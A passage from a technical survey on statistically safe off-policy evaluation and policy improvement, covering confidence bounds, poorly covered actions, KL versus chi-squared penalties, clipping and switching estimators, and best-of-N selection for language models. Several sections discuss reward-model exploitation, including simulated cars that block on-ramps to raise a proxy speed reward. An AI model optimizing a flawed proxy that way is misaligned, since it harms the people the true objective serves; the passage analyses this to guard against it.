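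An incremental version, Daedalus, deploys each accepted policy to collect more data and empties the test set after each acceptance. A variant called Daedalus2 keeps the old test data. Those data helped decide which policy to deploy, and that policy generated training data that shape the next candidate, so the test is no longer independent of the candidate. Thomas and colleagues recommend the variant anyway, because they expect this effect to be small compared with the benefit of a growing test set. In their experiments on three simulated problems, at most 0.6 percent of trials wrongly declared a policy safe, against an allowed 5 percent, which is reassuring for those problems but doesn't prove that the limit holds in general.

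The guarantee for Daedalus applies to each round separately. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" originally put the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds at no more than $2\delta$. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) changes this bound to $k\delta$, which reaches 1 after 20 rounds when $\delta=0.05$.

Testing only one candidate can also miss an improvement that the log would support. According to *CSPI-MT* (2024), a single candidate often fails when the data are noisy, and the operator then changes nothing. Its method therefore tests several candidates, using lower bounds that hold simultaneously. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) also tests several, but controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of bad policies among those that pass. This is a weaker guarantee than a small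 probability of accepting any bad policy.

### Splitting against using the whole log

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, compared splitting the data with two methods that use every record. They used about 13,000 records from a technology company's text-message experiment to choose among 2,949 policies. A policy was acceptable if it kept user retention at or above the baseline and raised messaging costs by no more than 50 percent. The first method that uses every record was a union bound over all the policies. The second, SNPL, adds random noise to each policy's lower bound, keeps a few policies that pass a noisy threshold, and then tests those few on the same records.

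The noise limits how much any one record can affect the selection, so the selected policies depend only weakly on the data. Slightly lowering the allowed failure probability is then enough to account for reusing the data in the final test. With the paper's settings, that probability drops from 10 percent to about 8 percent, and the final test has to cover at most 10 policies instead of 2,949.

With 12,000 records and bounds valid at any sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3 percent of simulations. Neither the union bound nor any of three splits, which used 25, 50 or 75 percent of the data for selection, exceeded 34 percent. In a synthetic problem with clearer effects and 2,500 policies, the order reversed:

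| Method | Returned a new policy | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound over all policies | 54% | 0.036 |
| Split, 25% for selection | 51% | 0.051 |
| Split, 50% for selection | 40% | 0.040 |
| Split, 75% for selection | 21% | 0.018 |
| SNPL | 20% | 0.024 |

The amount of noise may explain both results. By the paper's formulas, the noise added to each policy's bound in the text-message experiment had a scale of about 29, while the bounds differed by no more than about 2, so the selection step was close to a random draw of ten policies. A random draw works well if many candidates are acceptable and badly if few are. Cho and colleagues had built their 2,949 candidates from a separate, much larger part of the experiment's data, which may have made many of them acceptable.

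## Policies the log barely covers

Keeping the reward model independent of the held-out log does not help if the log has almost no records of the actions that the new policy takes. Suppose a page shows article B in one of every 10,000 visits and article A in the rest, and an analyst has 10,000 held-out records. The reward is always 0.5 when the page shows A and 0 when it shows B. The reward model correctly predicts 0.5 for A but predicts 1 for B, so $\hat\pi$ always shows B. The comparison policy always shows A. The predicted gap is $-0.5$, while the true regret is $0.5$.

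When the page shows B, the difference weight is $-10{,}000$ and the residual is $-1$, so each appearance of B adds 1 to the estimated error. A's residuals are zero and add nothing.

| Appearances of B | Share of logs | Estimated error | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 37% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 18% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 3 or more | 2.5 or more |

The estimate is unbiased, since the last column averages 0.5. But in 37 percent of logs B never appears, and both the estimated error and its measured variance are exactly zero. Only the range term of the empirical Bernstein bound of Maurer and Pontil is then left. The products of weight and residual can be as large as 10,000, so with $\delta=0.05$ this term is

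$$\frac{7\times10{,}000\times\ln 40}{3\times9{,}999}\approx8.6 .$$

The analyst can conclude that the regret is at most $-0.5+8.6=8.1$, but we already know that it is at most 1 because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

A sharper inequality would not solve the problem. Any method that reports a bound below 0.5 whenever B is missing will be wrong in 37 percent of logs, well above the 5 percent allowed. A valid method has to report at least 0.5 when B is missing, even if B actually earns 1, because a log without B looks the same whatever B earns. It takes about 30,000 records for the probability of missing B to fall to 5 percent.

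The direct method predicts a reward of 1 on every visit, so a confidence interval around its average has zero width and gives no sign that the estimate is wrong by 1. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) warns about such tight intervals around biased estimates, and pairs the direct method with a second estimator and a check on coverage. Pessimism would not show whether B is good, but it would stop the analyst from choosing B, since the guarantee for pessimism needs good coverage of only the comparison policy, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains.

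### Low test error and high regret

The reward model in this example has an average absolute error of only 0.0001 on the log. A reward model can have low error on the data distribution and still produce a policy with large regret, which *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) calls error-regret mismatch. The paper proves that, in reinforcement learning, a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret even in the worst case. But it also proves that for any fixed test error, there are realistic data distributions that allow a mismatch.

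A short calculation for contextual bandits shows how both can be true. Assume that $\hat\pi$ takes an action with the highest prediction in every context, and that every action has logging probability at least $\mu_{\min}>0$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $|\hat r-r^*|$ under the logging policy. The predicted gap is never positive, so

$$V(\pi_c)-V(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\big|\hat r-r^*\big|(x,a)\Big]\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}} .$$

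With ten uniformly logged actions, an error of 0.005 guarantees a regret of at most 0.05. When the rarest action has probability 1/10,000, the same guarantee requires an error of 0.000005.

However, for any fixed $\varepsilon$, the logging policy may take some action with probability only $\varepsilon$. The model can then be wrong by 1 at that action, as with the rarely shown article described earlier, and a policy that always takes that action can have regret close to 1.

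### Staying close to the logging policy

A common precaution, standard in training language models from human feedback, is to penalize the new policy for moving away from a reference policy. According to Fluri and colleagues, similar problems persist even with this penalty. How much the penalty helps depends on which measure of distance it uses.

Take the logging policy as the reference. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for any policy $\pi$ whose actions all have positive logging probability,

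$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[|\hat r-r^*|\big]\le\sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi\|\mu)\big)\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]} ,$$

where $1+\chi^2(\pi\|\mu)$ is the mean squared importance weight. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a version of this for differences in reward between two actions. For the policy that always shows B, the mean squared weight is 10,000 and the model's root mean squared error on the log is 0.01. The right-hand side is $100\times0.01=1$, which is exactly the model's error at B.

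The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual penalty, is only $\ln 10{,}000\approx9.2$ for the same policy. The table compares the two penalties when the analyst maximizes the predicted reward minus $\beta$ times the penalty and may randomize between A and B.

| $\beta$ | Probability of B with KL penalty | Probability of B with $\chi^2$ penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.035% |
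| 0.05 | 69% | 0.06% |
| 0.02 | nearly 100% | 0.13% |

Under the KL penalty, halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the policy's regret from nearly zero to 0.34. Under the $\chi^2$ penalty, regret stays below 0.001 throughout the table. But if the model were right and B really earned 1, the $\chi^2$ penalty would forgo almost all of the available gain of 0.5.

Huang and colleagues show that this difference is general. With a penalty that includes $\chi^2$, the best policy's importance weights grow at most in proportion to $1/\beta$ when $\beta$ is small, while with KL alone they can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$. They also construct a problem with two rare actions, one good and one worthless, and two candidate reward models that disagree about which is good. With constant probability the data contain neither action, so both models fit the data equally well. A small KL penalty then lets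 the policy follow the wrong model, and a large one keeps it too close to the reference policy to match the reward of a well-covered action.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the $\chi^2$ divergence into a lower bound on the improvement over a base policy. They assume that the predicted and true rewards have a correlation $k>0$ under the base policy, and that this policy gives positive probability to everything the new policy does. With $\mu$ as the base policy, the bound for a contextual bandit is

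$$\frac{V(\pi)-V(\mu)}{\sigma}\ge\frac1k\left(\frac{V_{\hat r}(\pi)-V_{\hat r}(\mu)}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-k^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\|\mu)}\right),$$

where $V_{\hat r}$ is the value computed with the reward model, and $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true and predicted rewards under $\mu$. With $k=0.9$ and $\chi^2=1$, the penalty is 0.44 standard deviations. A predicted gain of one standard deviation then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63.

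The theorem does not apply to the page with two articles, where the correlation is $-1$ because the model ranks them in the wrong order. For a policy with a divergence of 9,999, even a correlation of 0.9999 leaves a penalty of 1.4 standard deviations. An analyst would need to know the correlation to about four decimal places, and cannot estimate it that accurately from a log that lacks the rare action.

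For sequences of decisions, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the states a policy reaches as well as to its actions. One of their tests used a traffic simulator in which the reward model was the average speed of all vehicles. Without a penalty, the trained cars blocked motorway on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely, and total commuting time rose far above the base policy's. With the $\chi^2$ penalty, commuting time fell below the base policy's.

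### A limit for every estimator

Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017) prove in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* that, without assumptions about the rewards, no estimator can improve on importance weighting by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it avoids large weights.

They fix the distribution of contexts, the logging policy and the policy $\pi$ to be evaluated. An adversary then chooses the rewards, whose means must lie between 0 and $R$ and whose variance may not exceed $\sigma^2$. (Both limits may depend on the context and action.) Suppose the contexts have a continuous distribution, so that no context ever repeats. Suppose also that slightly more than the second moment of the weighted limits $w\sigma$ and $wR$ is finite, and that the log is long enough. Then every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least

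$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2\sigma^2]+\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2R^2]}{700\,n} .$$

The importance-weighted estimate achieves this up to a constant, and so does the doubly robust estimate if its predictions lie between 0 and $R$. If $\pi$ always takes an action with logging probability $p$, the mean squared weight is $1/p$, so the error is of order $1/\sqrt{pn}$. Other estimates could still do better in practice, because the constant is loose. With noiseless rewards, the upper and lower bounds on mean squared error differ by a factor of 700, or about 26 in the typical error.

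The second term of the bound remains even when rewards have no noise. In the proof, a coin toss for each context and action sets the mean reward to 0 or $R$. The reward is then a fixed function of context and action, but each context appears only once, so the records can't be distinguished from records of random rewards. An estimator therefore can't do better than it would if the rewards were random. If the page has only 100 kinds of visitor, each appearing many times, simple averages recover the mean rewards and the second term disappears.

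The theorem concerns the value of one policy, but regret against the logging policy is no easier to estimate. The plain average of the logged rewards estimates $V(\mu)$ accurately, so nearly all the difficulty lies in $V(\hat\pi)$. In a simulation where Girard and colleagues changed only the logging policy, every method they tested did worse as the guaranteed minimum probability of each action fell. For sequences of decisions, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) cites proofs that, with insufficient coverage, the number of records any method needs can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

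### Assuming that the model class contains the truth

An analyst can avoid the lower bound of Wang and colleagues by assuming more about the rewards. If the reward model is consistent, meaning its predictions converge to $r^*$ as the log grows, the term with $R^2$ drops out in the large-sample limit, but the noise term still contains the squared weights. A stronger assumption can remove the dependence on the weights.

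Realizability is the assumption that $r^*$ belongs to a known class $\mathcal F$ of reward functions. Suppose every article has a known quality score $z$, and rewards equal $\alpha z$ for some unknown $\alpha$. If article A has a score of 0.5 and article B has a score of 1, any error in the estimate of $\alpha$ causes twice as large an error in B's predicted reward as in A's. Records of A alone are therefore enough to estimate B's reward, even if the page rarely shows B.

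Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making*, measure this with policy transfer coefficients. The log transfers to a policy $\pi$ with exponent $\theta$ and factor $C$ if every function $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*-f]\big)^{2\theta}\le C\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r^*-f)^2\big] .$$

This inequality relates the average error under $\pi$, which is the error that matters, to the error we can measure from the log. In the example with quality scores, $\theta=1$ and $C\approx4$, while the largest importance weight is 10,000.

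For a function class of dimension $d$, some problems with $\theta\ge1$ provably leave any method with a regret of order at least $(Cd/n)^{1/(2\theta)}$ when the log is long enough. One algorithm achieves the same rate, up to logarithmic factors and a dependence on the number of actions. At each step, it considers the functions that fit the log nearly as well as the best one and picks the one that gives the current policy the lowest value. It then shifts the policy's probability towards actions that this function rates highly. The algorithm doesn't require $\theta$ or $C$ as inputs.

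The exponent describes cases where a log is informative but regret shrinks slowly as records are added. Suppose actions are numbers between $-1$ and 1, and the reward is 1 above an unknown threshold and 0 below it. The true threshold is 0, and just above it the logging policy takes action $a$ with density proportional to $a^3$. Misplacing the threshold at a small $t>0$ changes the estimated value of a uniformly random policy in proportion to $t$, but changes the squared error on the log in proportion to $t^4$. The exponent is therefore 2, the regret shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes 16 times as many records.

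Nguyen-Tang and Arora also consider an operator who can run $m$ live rounds as well as use the log. In the worst case, combining the two sources gives no better rate than using the more informative one alone. Live rounds give a regret of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, so with $\theta=1$ the log is worth roughly $n/C$ live rounds. In the two-article example, 10,000 records are worth about 2,500 live rounds if the quality-score model is correct. Without that model, $C$ is about 10,000, so the same records are worth about one live round.

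But we can't tell from the records whether the model is correct. Article A earns 0.5, so fitting $\alpha z$ to the log gives $\alpha=1$ and predicts a reward of 1 for B, the same wrong prediction as at the start of this section. No value of $\alpha$ fits both true rewards, 0.5 for A and 0 for B, but the model fits a log without B perfectly.

### Clipping large weights

The analyst can also accept some bias to keep the weights small. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) sets every weight above a threshold to zero instead of capping it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the lost value is between zero and the uncovered mass, which is the probability that $\pi$ takes an action whose weight exceeds the threshold. The analyst can estimate this mass without using rewards, as 1 minus the average weight after this change.

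The width of the resulting confidence interval has two parts. The first comes from estimating the clipped value and shrinks as the log grows. The second comes from the uncovered mass and shrinks only if the logging policy takes the missing actions more often. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) derives bounds with the same two parts for broader measures of performance.

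For the policy that always shows B, any threshold below 10,000 gives a clipped value of 0 and an uncovered mass of 1. The interval therefore runs from 0 to 1, which accurately reflects how little information the log contains about B.

Clipping is more useful when the problem affects only a few contexts. In the running example with 100,000 records, the policies disagree on 5 percent of contexts. Suppose that on a fifth of these, or 1 percent of all contexts, the chosen policy's action has a logging probability of 1/10,000 instead of 0.1. If the analyst keeps all the weights, the one-sided Bernstein margin for the estimated error is 0.22, mostly because of the range term. A margin this large is useless because the regret cannot exceed 0.05.

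The analyst can instead use the known logging probabilities to set those contexts aside before looking at any held-out rewards. The excluded contexts can add at most 0.01 to the regret. The margin for the remaining 4 percent is 0.0023, so the total allowance is 0.0123, provided that $\hat\pi$ chooses the action with the highest predicted reward and the predicted gap can be dropped. More records would shrink the 0.0023 but not the 0.01. Keeping all the weights would give a tighter bound only with more than about three million records.

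### Switching to the reward model

Clipping treats the discarded rewards as zero, although a reward model may offer a better guess. The SWITCH estimator of Wang and colleagues uses importance weighting for actions whose weight is at most $\tau$ and the reward model's predictions for the others. For rewards with means and predictions between 0 and 1, its mean squared error is at most

$$\frac2n\Big(\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\sigma^2+1)\,w^2\,\mathbf 1(w\le\tau)\big]+\Pr_\pi(w>\tau)\Big)+\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(\hat r-r^*)\,\mathbf 1(w>\tau)\big]\Big)^2 .$$

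The last term is the squared bias and doesn't shrink with $n$. The estimator is the direct method when $\tau=0$ and ordinary importance weighting when $\tau$ is very large. The SWITCH-DR variant uses the doubly robust estimate for the small weights.

Whether switching is better than clipping depends on the missing rewards. For article B, switching gives a value of 1 and clipping gives 0. Clipping is right because B earns 0, but switching would be right if B earned 1.

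The bias is hard to measure accurately on held-out data. The natural estimate is the average of $w(\hat r-r)$ over the logged actions with weights above $\tau$, counting all other records as zero, but this brings back the large weights that switching removed. For article B, it equals the estimated error in the first table, which is zero whenever B is missing. If the log contained enough records to measure the bias accurately, the analyst would not need to switch.

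Because the bias is unknown, Wang and colleagues choose the threshold $\tau$ that minimizes the estimated variance plus the square of the largest possible bias. This rule is conservative about the reward model, but its variance estimate still comes from the log. If B is missing from the log, the estimated variance is zero even at $\tau=10{,}000$, and so is the allowance for bias. The rule therefore chooses this threshold, and SWITCH-DR becomes the ordinary doubly robust estimate, which gives B a value of 1 with no sign of a problem.

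### Actions with zero logging probability

When an action's logging probability is zero, even an unlimited log contains no evidence about it. Importance weighting then counts the missing rewards as zero, which can make an untested policy look perfect, as with the log of complaints described earlier. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) gives an example with rewards between $-1$ and 0, where a good policy has a value of $-0.1$ and a bad one $-0.7$. If the bad policy takes unlogged actions at least 60 percent of the time, the search may select it no matter how much data there is.

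They also prove that, for any class containing the logging policy, there is some reward distribution under which the policy with the highest importance-weighted value can fall short of the best one by the range of rewards times the largest uncovered mass in the class. Rescaling the rewards does not remove this possibility. For example, if actions missing from the log count as the worst outcome, the search avoids them even when they are excellent.

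One remedy is to forbid unlogged actions, but the system must then compute the old logging policy's probabilities for every new visitor. Another is to fill in the missing rewards with a model, which brings back the bias discussed above. Sachdeva and colleagues found that restricting the search to policies that seldom take unlogged actions was particularly effective. The average importance weight helps enforce this limit because its expected value is 1 minus the uncovered mass.

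*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) instead reports a range of values consistent with the data. It estimates the covered part of a policy's value as usual and bounds the rest. If rewards are known only to lie between 0 and 1, the interval is as wide as the probability that the policy picks an action the log doesn't cover. The paper narrows the interval by assuming that an action's mean reward changes gradually between similar contexts. Suppose a page never shows article 7 to visitors over 60, and the article's click rate at age 60 is 5 percent. If that rate changes by at most 0.1 percentage points per year of age, the rate at age 70 must be between 4 and 6 percent.

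As the log grows, Khan and colleagues' interval converges to the narrowest one that the smoothness assumption allows. The assumed rate of change has to come from outside the uncovered region, so they suggest trying several values to see how much the conclusion depends on it. Their method extrapolates between contexts separately for each action. It can use data on article 7 from younger visitors to narrow the range for older ones, but it cannot narrow the range for an article that the page has never shown.

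## Language models: best-of-N selection and preference data

For a language model, the context is a prompt and the action is a whole answer. There are so many possible answers that the log contains almost none of those a new policy would write, so coverage is usually poor. Best-of-N sampling is an exception. The model produces $N$ answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one that a score model rates highest. Every candidate comes from the original model, so a log of that model's answers covers the new policy, and the importance weights have a known upper bound.

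### The weight of a best-of-N answer

Let the logging policy $\mu$ be single sampling, in which the model writes one answer and returns it. For an answer $a$, let $F$ be its score rank, the probability that a fresh answer to the same prompt scores lower. Suppose ties are rare enough to ignore. Best-of-N returns $a$ when one of the $N$ draws is $a$ and the other $N-1$ all score lower. Any of the $N$ draws can be the one that produces $a$, so

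$$\pi_N(a\mid x)=N\,\mu(a\mid x)\,F^{N-1},\qquad w=\frac{\pi_N(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}=N\,F^{N-1}.$$

The probability of the answer cancels. Since $F$ is at most 1, the weight never exceeds $N$. With $N=16$, the weight is 0.0005 for the median answer and 13.8 for an answer at the 99th percentile, and only the top 17 percent of answers have a weight above 1.

Under single sampling, the rank is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The weight therefore averages 1, as it must, and its second moment is

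$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]=\int_0^1N^2u^{2N-2}\,du=\frac{N^2}{2N-1}.$$

For $N=16$ this is $256/31\approx8.3$. The result is the same for every prompt, answer length and score model. A score model that rates answers at random produces the same distribution of weights as a perfect one.

When scores tie and the system breaks ties at random, the weight is $(F^N-F_-^N)/(F-F_-)$, where $F_-$ is the probability that a fresh answer scores below $a$ and $F$ is the probability that it scores no higher than $a$. This weight is the average of $Nu^{N-1}$ over $u$ between $F_-$ and $F$, so it still cannot exceed $N$, and averaging cannot increase the second moment.

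As with article B, the Kullback–Leibler divergence makes the change look smaller than the mean squared weight does. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) quotes the known upper bound on the divergence, $\ln N-1+1/N$, which is 1.8 for $N=16$ and 4.5 for $N=256$. Over the same range, the mean squared weight rises from 8.3 to 128.

### How long the log must be

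Take single sampling as the comparison policy. The difference weight is $1-NF^{N-1}$, with mean square $N^2/(2N-1)-1=(N-1)^2/(2N-1)$. Suppose the mean squared residual is 0.09 at every rank, the value in the running example. For $N\ge2$, Bernstein's inequality then gives the estimated error a one-sided margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.09\,(N-1)^2\ln(1/\delta)}{(2N-1)\,n}}+\frac{2(N-1)\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

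The last column of the table gives the number of records that brings this margin down to one percentage point with $\delta=0.05$.

| $N$ | Largest weight | Mean squared weight | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.3 | 8,100 |
| 16 | 16 | 8.3 | 45,000 |
| 64 | 64 | 32 | 193,000 |
| 256 | 256 | 128 | 785,000 |

For large $N$, the number of records needed grows in proportion to $N$. An analyst who uses the log to choose among eight values of $N$ needs about 1.7 times as many records, because a union bound over the eight values replaces $\ln20$ with $\ln160$.

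If the score model is also the reward model, the highest of $N$ predictions is on average at least as high as a single one, so the predicted gap is never positive and the analyst can drop it as before. This gives a valid upper bound on the loss from switching to best-of-N. To prove that best-of-N is an improvement, the analyst will usually have to keep the gap.

### Estimating the weights from extra samples

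An analyst who uses a model through a commercial interface often can't see the probabilities of its answers, but can request more answers. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, use these extra answers in an estimator called BoN-DR. For each prompt, the log contains one answer with a known reward, and the analyst draws a pool of $M$ more answers. The analyst scores these answers but does not need their rewards.

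The simplest way to estimate the weight would be to put the share of pool answers that score lower into $NF^{N-1}$. This is biased, because the average of a power is not the power of the average. BoN-DR instead considers every group of $N-1$ pool answers and counts the groups that the logged answer would beat. If $L$ of the $M$ pool answers score lower and there are no ties, the estimated weight is

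$$\hat w=N\binom{L}{N-1}\bigg/\binom{M}{N-1}.$$

With $N=4$, $M=10$ and $L=8$, the estimate is $4\times56/120\approx1.87$, while the biased version is $4\times0.8^3\approx2.05$. The estimate is unbiased whenever $M\ge N-1$, and it never exceeds $N$.

The remaining step is a doubly robust estimate. A reward estimate $\hat r$ predicts the reward of each answer. $\hat r$ can be separate from the score model, which is useful because a score can rank answers well without being on the scale of the true reward. For each prompt, the estimator averages $\hat r$ over the winners of all groups of $N$ answers from the pool and the log, then adds $\hat w$ times the residual of the logged answer. The same pool works for every $N$. The estimate is unbiased, and a larger pool reduces its variance. In a simulation with $N=256$, the variance was 34 percent higher than with exact weights for a pool of 256 answers,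 and 2 percent higher for a pool of 4,096.

Schweisthal and colleagues give two rules for choosing $N$. The first picks the value with the highest estimated reward. The second, a pessimistic rule, picks the $N$ whose improvement over the unmodified model has the highest lower confidence bound, and keeps $N=1$ if no bound is above zero. The bounds have to hold for all candidate values at once. Instead of using a union bound, the researchers simulate the joint error of the estimates by multiplying each prompt's deviation from the average by a random number, which accounts for the estimates sharing the same records.

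The guarantees are asymptotic. If the score model and reward estimate are fixed independently of the log, the estimate approaches a normal distribution as $n$ grows, even when the reward estimate is wrong. The probability that the second rule picks a policy worse than the unmodified model is at most $\alpha$ plus a quantity that tends to zero, with no stated rate. A bound for finite $n$ is possible because the prompts are independent and the estimated weights never exceed $N$, so Bernstein's inequality applies. Its margin is slightly wider than the one above because of the noise in the estimated ranks.

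### Results on school mathematics

GSM8K is a collection of math word problems in which an answer earns 1 if its final number is correct and 0 otherwise. Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 answers to each problem from each of three small language models and scored them with two reward models, OASST and Skywork. They used 3,500 problems to fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities of being correct. On another 3,973 problems, they revealed whether one randomly chosen answer per problem was correct and used the other 511 answers as the pool. They then measured the true performance of the chosen $N$ on the 1,319 official test problems, using all 512 answers to each.

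At $N=256$ the bias of BoN-DR was below one percentage point in all six combinations of language model and score model, but its nominal 95 percent intervals were 13 to 36 points wide and contained the true value only 75 to 90 percent of the time. The intervals are wide because of the weights. By the formula above, 3,973 records at $N=256$ are worth about $3{,}973/128\approx31$ records of direct observation, and ranking against only 511 answers lowers this to about 23. The measured figure was about 25. The low coverage probably comes from the problem seen with article B. If a log happens to lack the rare high-ranked answers with large residuals, the measured variance is too small.

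With 3,973 records and a mean squared residual of 0.09, Bernstein's margin is 0.039 at $N=16$ and 0.26 at $N=256$. The margin of 0.26 is larger than every improvement in the experiment, so an analyst relying on it would not have approved $N=256$.

Averaging the reward estimate alone, without the correction from logged rewards, gave values off by 1 to 10 points at $N=256$. The intervals were so narrow that they never contained the true value from $N=4$ upwards. Its typical error at $N=256$ was still smaller than that of BoN-DR in all six combinations, because a small, consistent bias can add less error than a large variance.

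The table gives the average change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with single sampling. The candidate values of N were the powers of two from 1 to 256.

| Score model and language model | Always $N=256$ | Reward estimate alone | BoN-DR, highest estimate | BoN-DR, highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, Gemma-2-2B | 4.23 | 4.84 | 4.51 | 3.98 |
| OASST, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | 0.33 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
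| OASST, Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | −0.28 | −0.82 | −0.19 |
| Skywork, Gemma-2-2B | 23.71 | 23.71 | 22.91 | 20.57 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 15.92 | 15.92 | 15.07 | 14.12 |
| Skywork, Qwen3.5-4B | 3.11 | 3.11 | 2.91 | 2.23 |

With the OASST scores, the returned answer's score kept rising with $N$, while accuracy peaked and then fell. For Qwen, the best choice was $N=1$. Choosing the $N$ with the highest BoN-DR estimate made Qwen worse in 73 percent of repetitions, and choosing the $N$ with the highest lower bound did so in 14 percent. For Llama, the figures were 53 and 12 percent. Both lower-bound rates exceed the allowed 5 percent, as one would expect from intervals that are too narrow. Using importance weights without a reward estimate reduced the rate of harm to 1 percent or less, but with the Skywork scores it gained only 0.38 of the available 3.11 points for Qwen.

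The reward estimate alone did better on average than the lower-bound rule in five of the six rows, but in the sixth it made the model worse every time. Schweisthal and colleagues also simulated a worse case, in which both the score model and the reward estimate overrated a few rare, poor actions. Choosing $N$ with the reward estimate alone gave $N=256$ and lost 0.38 in value, while BoN-DR with the lower bound gained 0.067 out of a possible 0.071.

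### Regret bounds from the score model's error

A fixed $N$ also limits the error-regret mismatch described in the previous section. If the score model predicts the reward with a root mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ under single sampling, then dropping the predicted gap and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$V(\mu)-V(\pi_N)\le\frac{N-1}{\sqrt{2N-1}}\;\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.02$, best-of-16 can be at most 0.054 worse than single sampling, and best-of-256 at most 0.23 worse. The guarantee weakens as $N$ grows because stronger selection can concentrate on answers whose quality the reward model overestimates.

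Aminian and colleagues compare best-of-N with a more demanding policy, one that always returns the truly best answer. For a given prompt, let $e$ be the score model's largest error on any answer, $\hat p$ the probability that one sample has the highest possible score, and $p^*$ the probability that one sample is truly the best answer. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the regret is

$$e\left(\frac1{\sqrt{\hat p}}+\frac1{\sqrt{p^*}}\right)+\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(1+\frac{1/\hat p-1}{N}\right)} .$$

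This bound improves with $N$ because $e$ already covers the worst answer that selection could find. But it is loose enough that with $e=0.02$, $\hat p=0.01$, $p^*=0.04$ and $N=256$, it comes to 1.11, more than the full range of rewards. A direct argument gives a tighter bound. An error of at most $e$ on every answer can distort the comparison of two policies by at most $2e$, and best-of-N misses the top-scoring answers with probability $(1-\hat p)^N$, so the regret is at most $0.04+0.076=0.116$.

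Their theorem is more useful for soft best-of-N, which returns each of the $N$ answers with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\text{score}}$. The bound then uses an average that emphasizes large errors instead of the largest error, but it has an extra term $\ln(1/p^*)/\beta$. A score model that is badly wrong about only a few answers can therefore have a smaller bound with soft selection than with ordinary best-of-N. Soft selection also lowers the largest weight, to $N/(1+(N-1)e^{-\beta})$ for scores between 0 and 1. For $N=16$ and $\beta=2$, that is 5.3 instead of 16. In an experiment with a one-billion-parameter language model, a weak reward model made answers worse at large $N$, and soft selection reduced this decline.

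Aminian and colleagues' bounds cannot be computed from a held-out log alone. They require the largest error, which covers answers the model may never have written, and $p^*$, which depends on knowing which answer is best. The bounds show when best-of-N should work, and the Bernstein calculation gives a number for a particular log.

### Preferences instead of rewards

Many logs of language models contain no rewards. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into a reward model, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden reward and that

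$$\Pr(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2))}} .$$

This formula depends only on the difference between rewards. If a reward model assigns two answers rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, it predicts that people prefer the first 73 percent of the time, and it predicts the same for rewards of 5.2 and 4.2. If someone prefers the second answer, the preference label is 0 and the prediction is off by 0.73, but we can't tell which answer's reward is wrong. We can't compute a residual for either answer because we don't observe its true reward.

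The unknown constant does not affect regret, which also depends only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt. We can obtain the missing residual by defining a policy's value as its win rate, the probability that its answer beats an answer from a fixed reference model. The prompt and the opposing answer then form the context, the other answer is the action, and the preference label is the reward. The label minus its predicted probability is an ordinary residual, and the earlier bounds apply unchanged as long as the two logged answers are independent draws.

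Schweisthal and colleagues extend BoN-DR in this way. If both logged answers come from the reference model, the weight is again $NF^{N-1}$ for the first answer, and the second needs no weight. Single sampling has a win rate of one half. Best-of-16 can reach at most $16/17$, or 94 percent, which happens when the score model always agrees with the person. A win rate doesn't measure the size of each win, so a policy that is slightly better on most prompts and disastrous on a few can still have a high win rate.

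### Why whole-answer weights become extreme

The way best-of-N selects answers limits how large the weights can get, but a policy produced by further training has no such limit. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. If the new model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5 percent higher than the old one did, the answer's weight is $1.05^{200}\approx17{,}000$. If each is 5 percent lower, the weight is 0.000035. Methods that weight both answers in a pair multiply two such weights.

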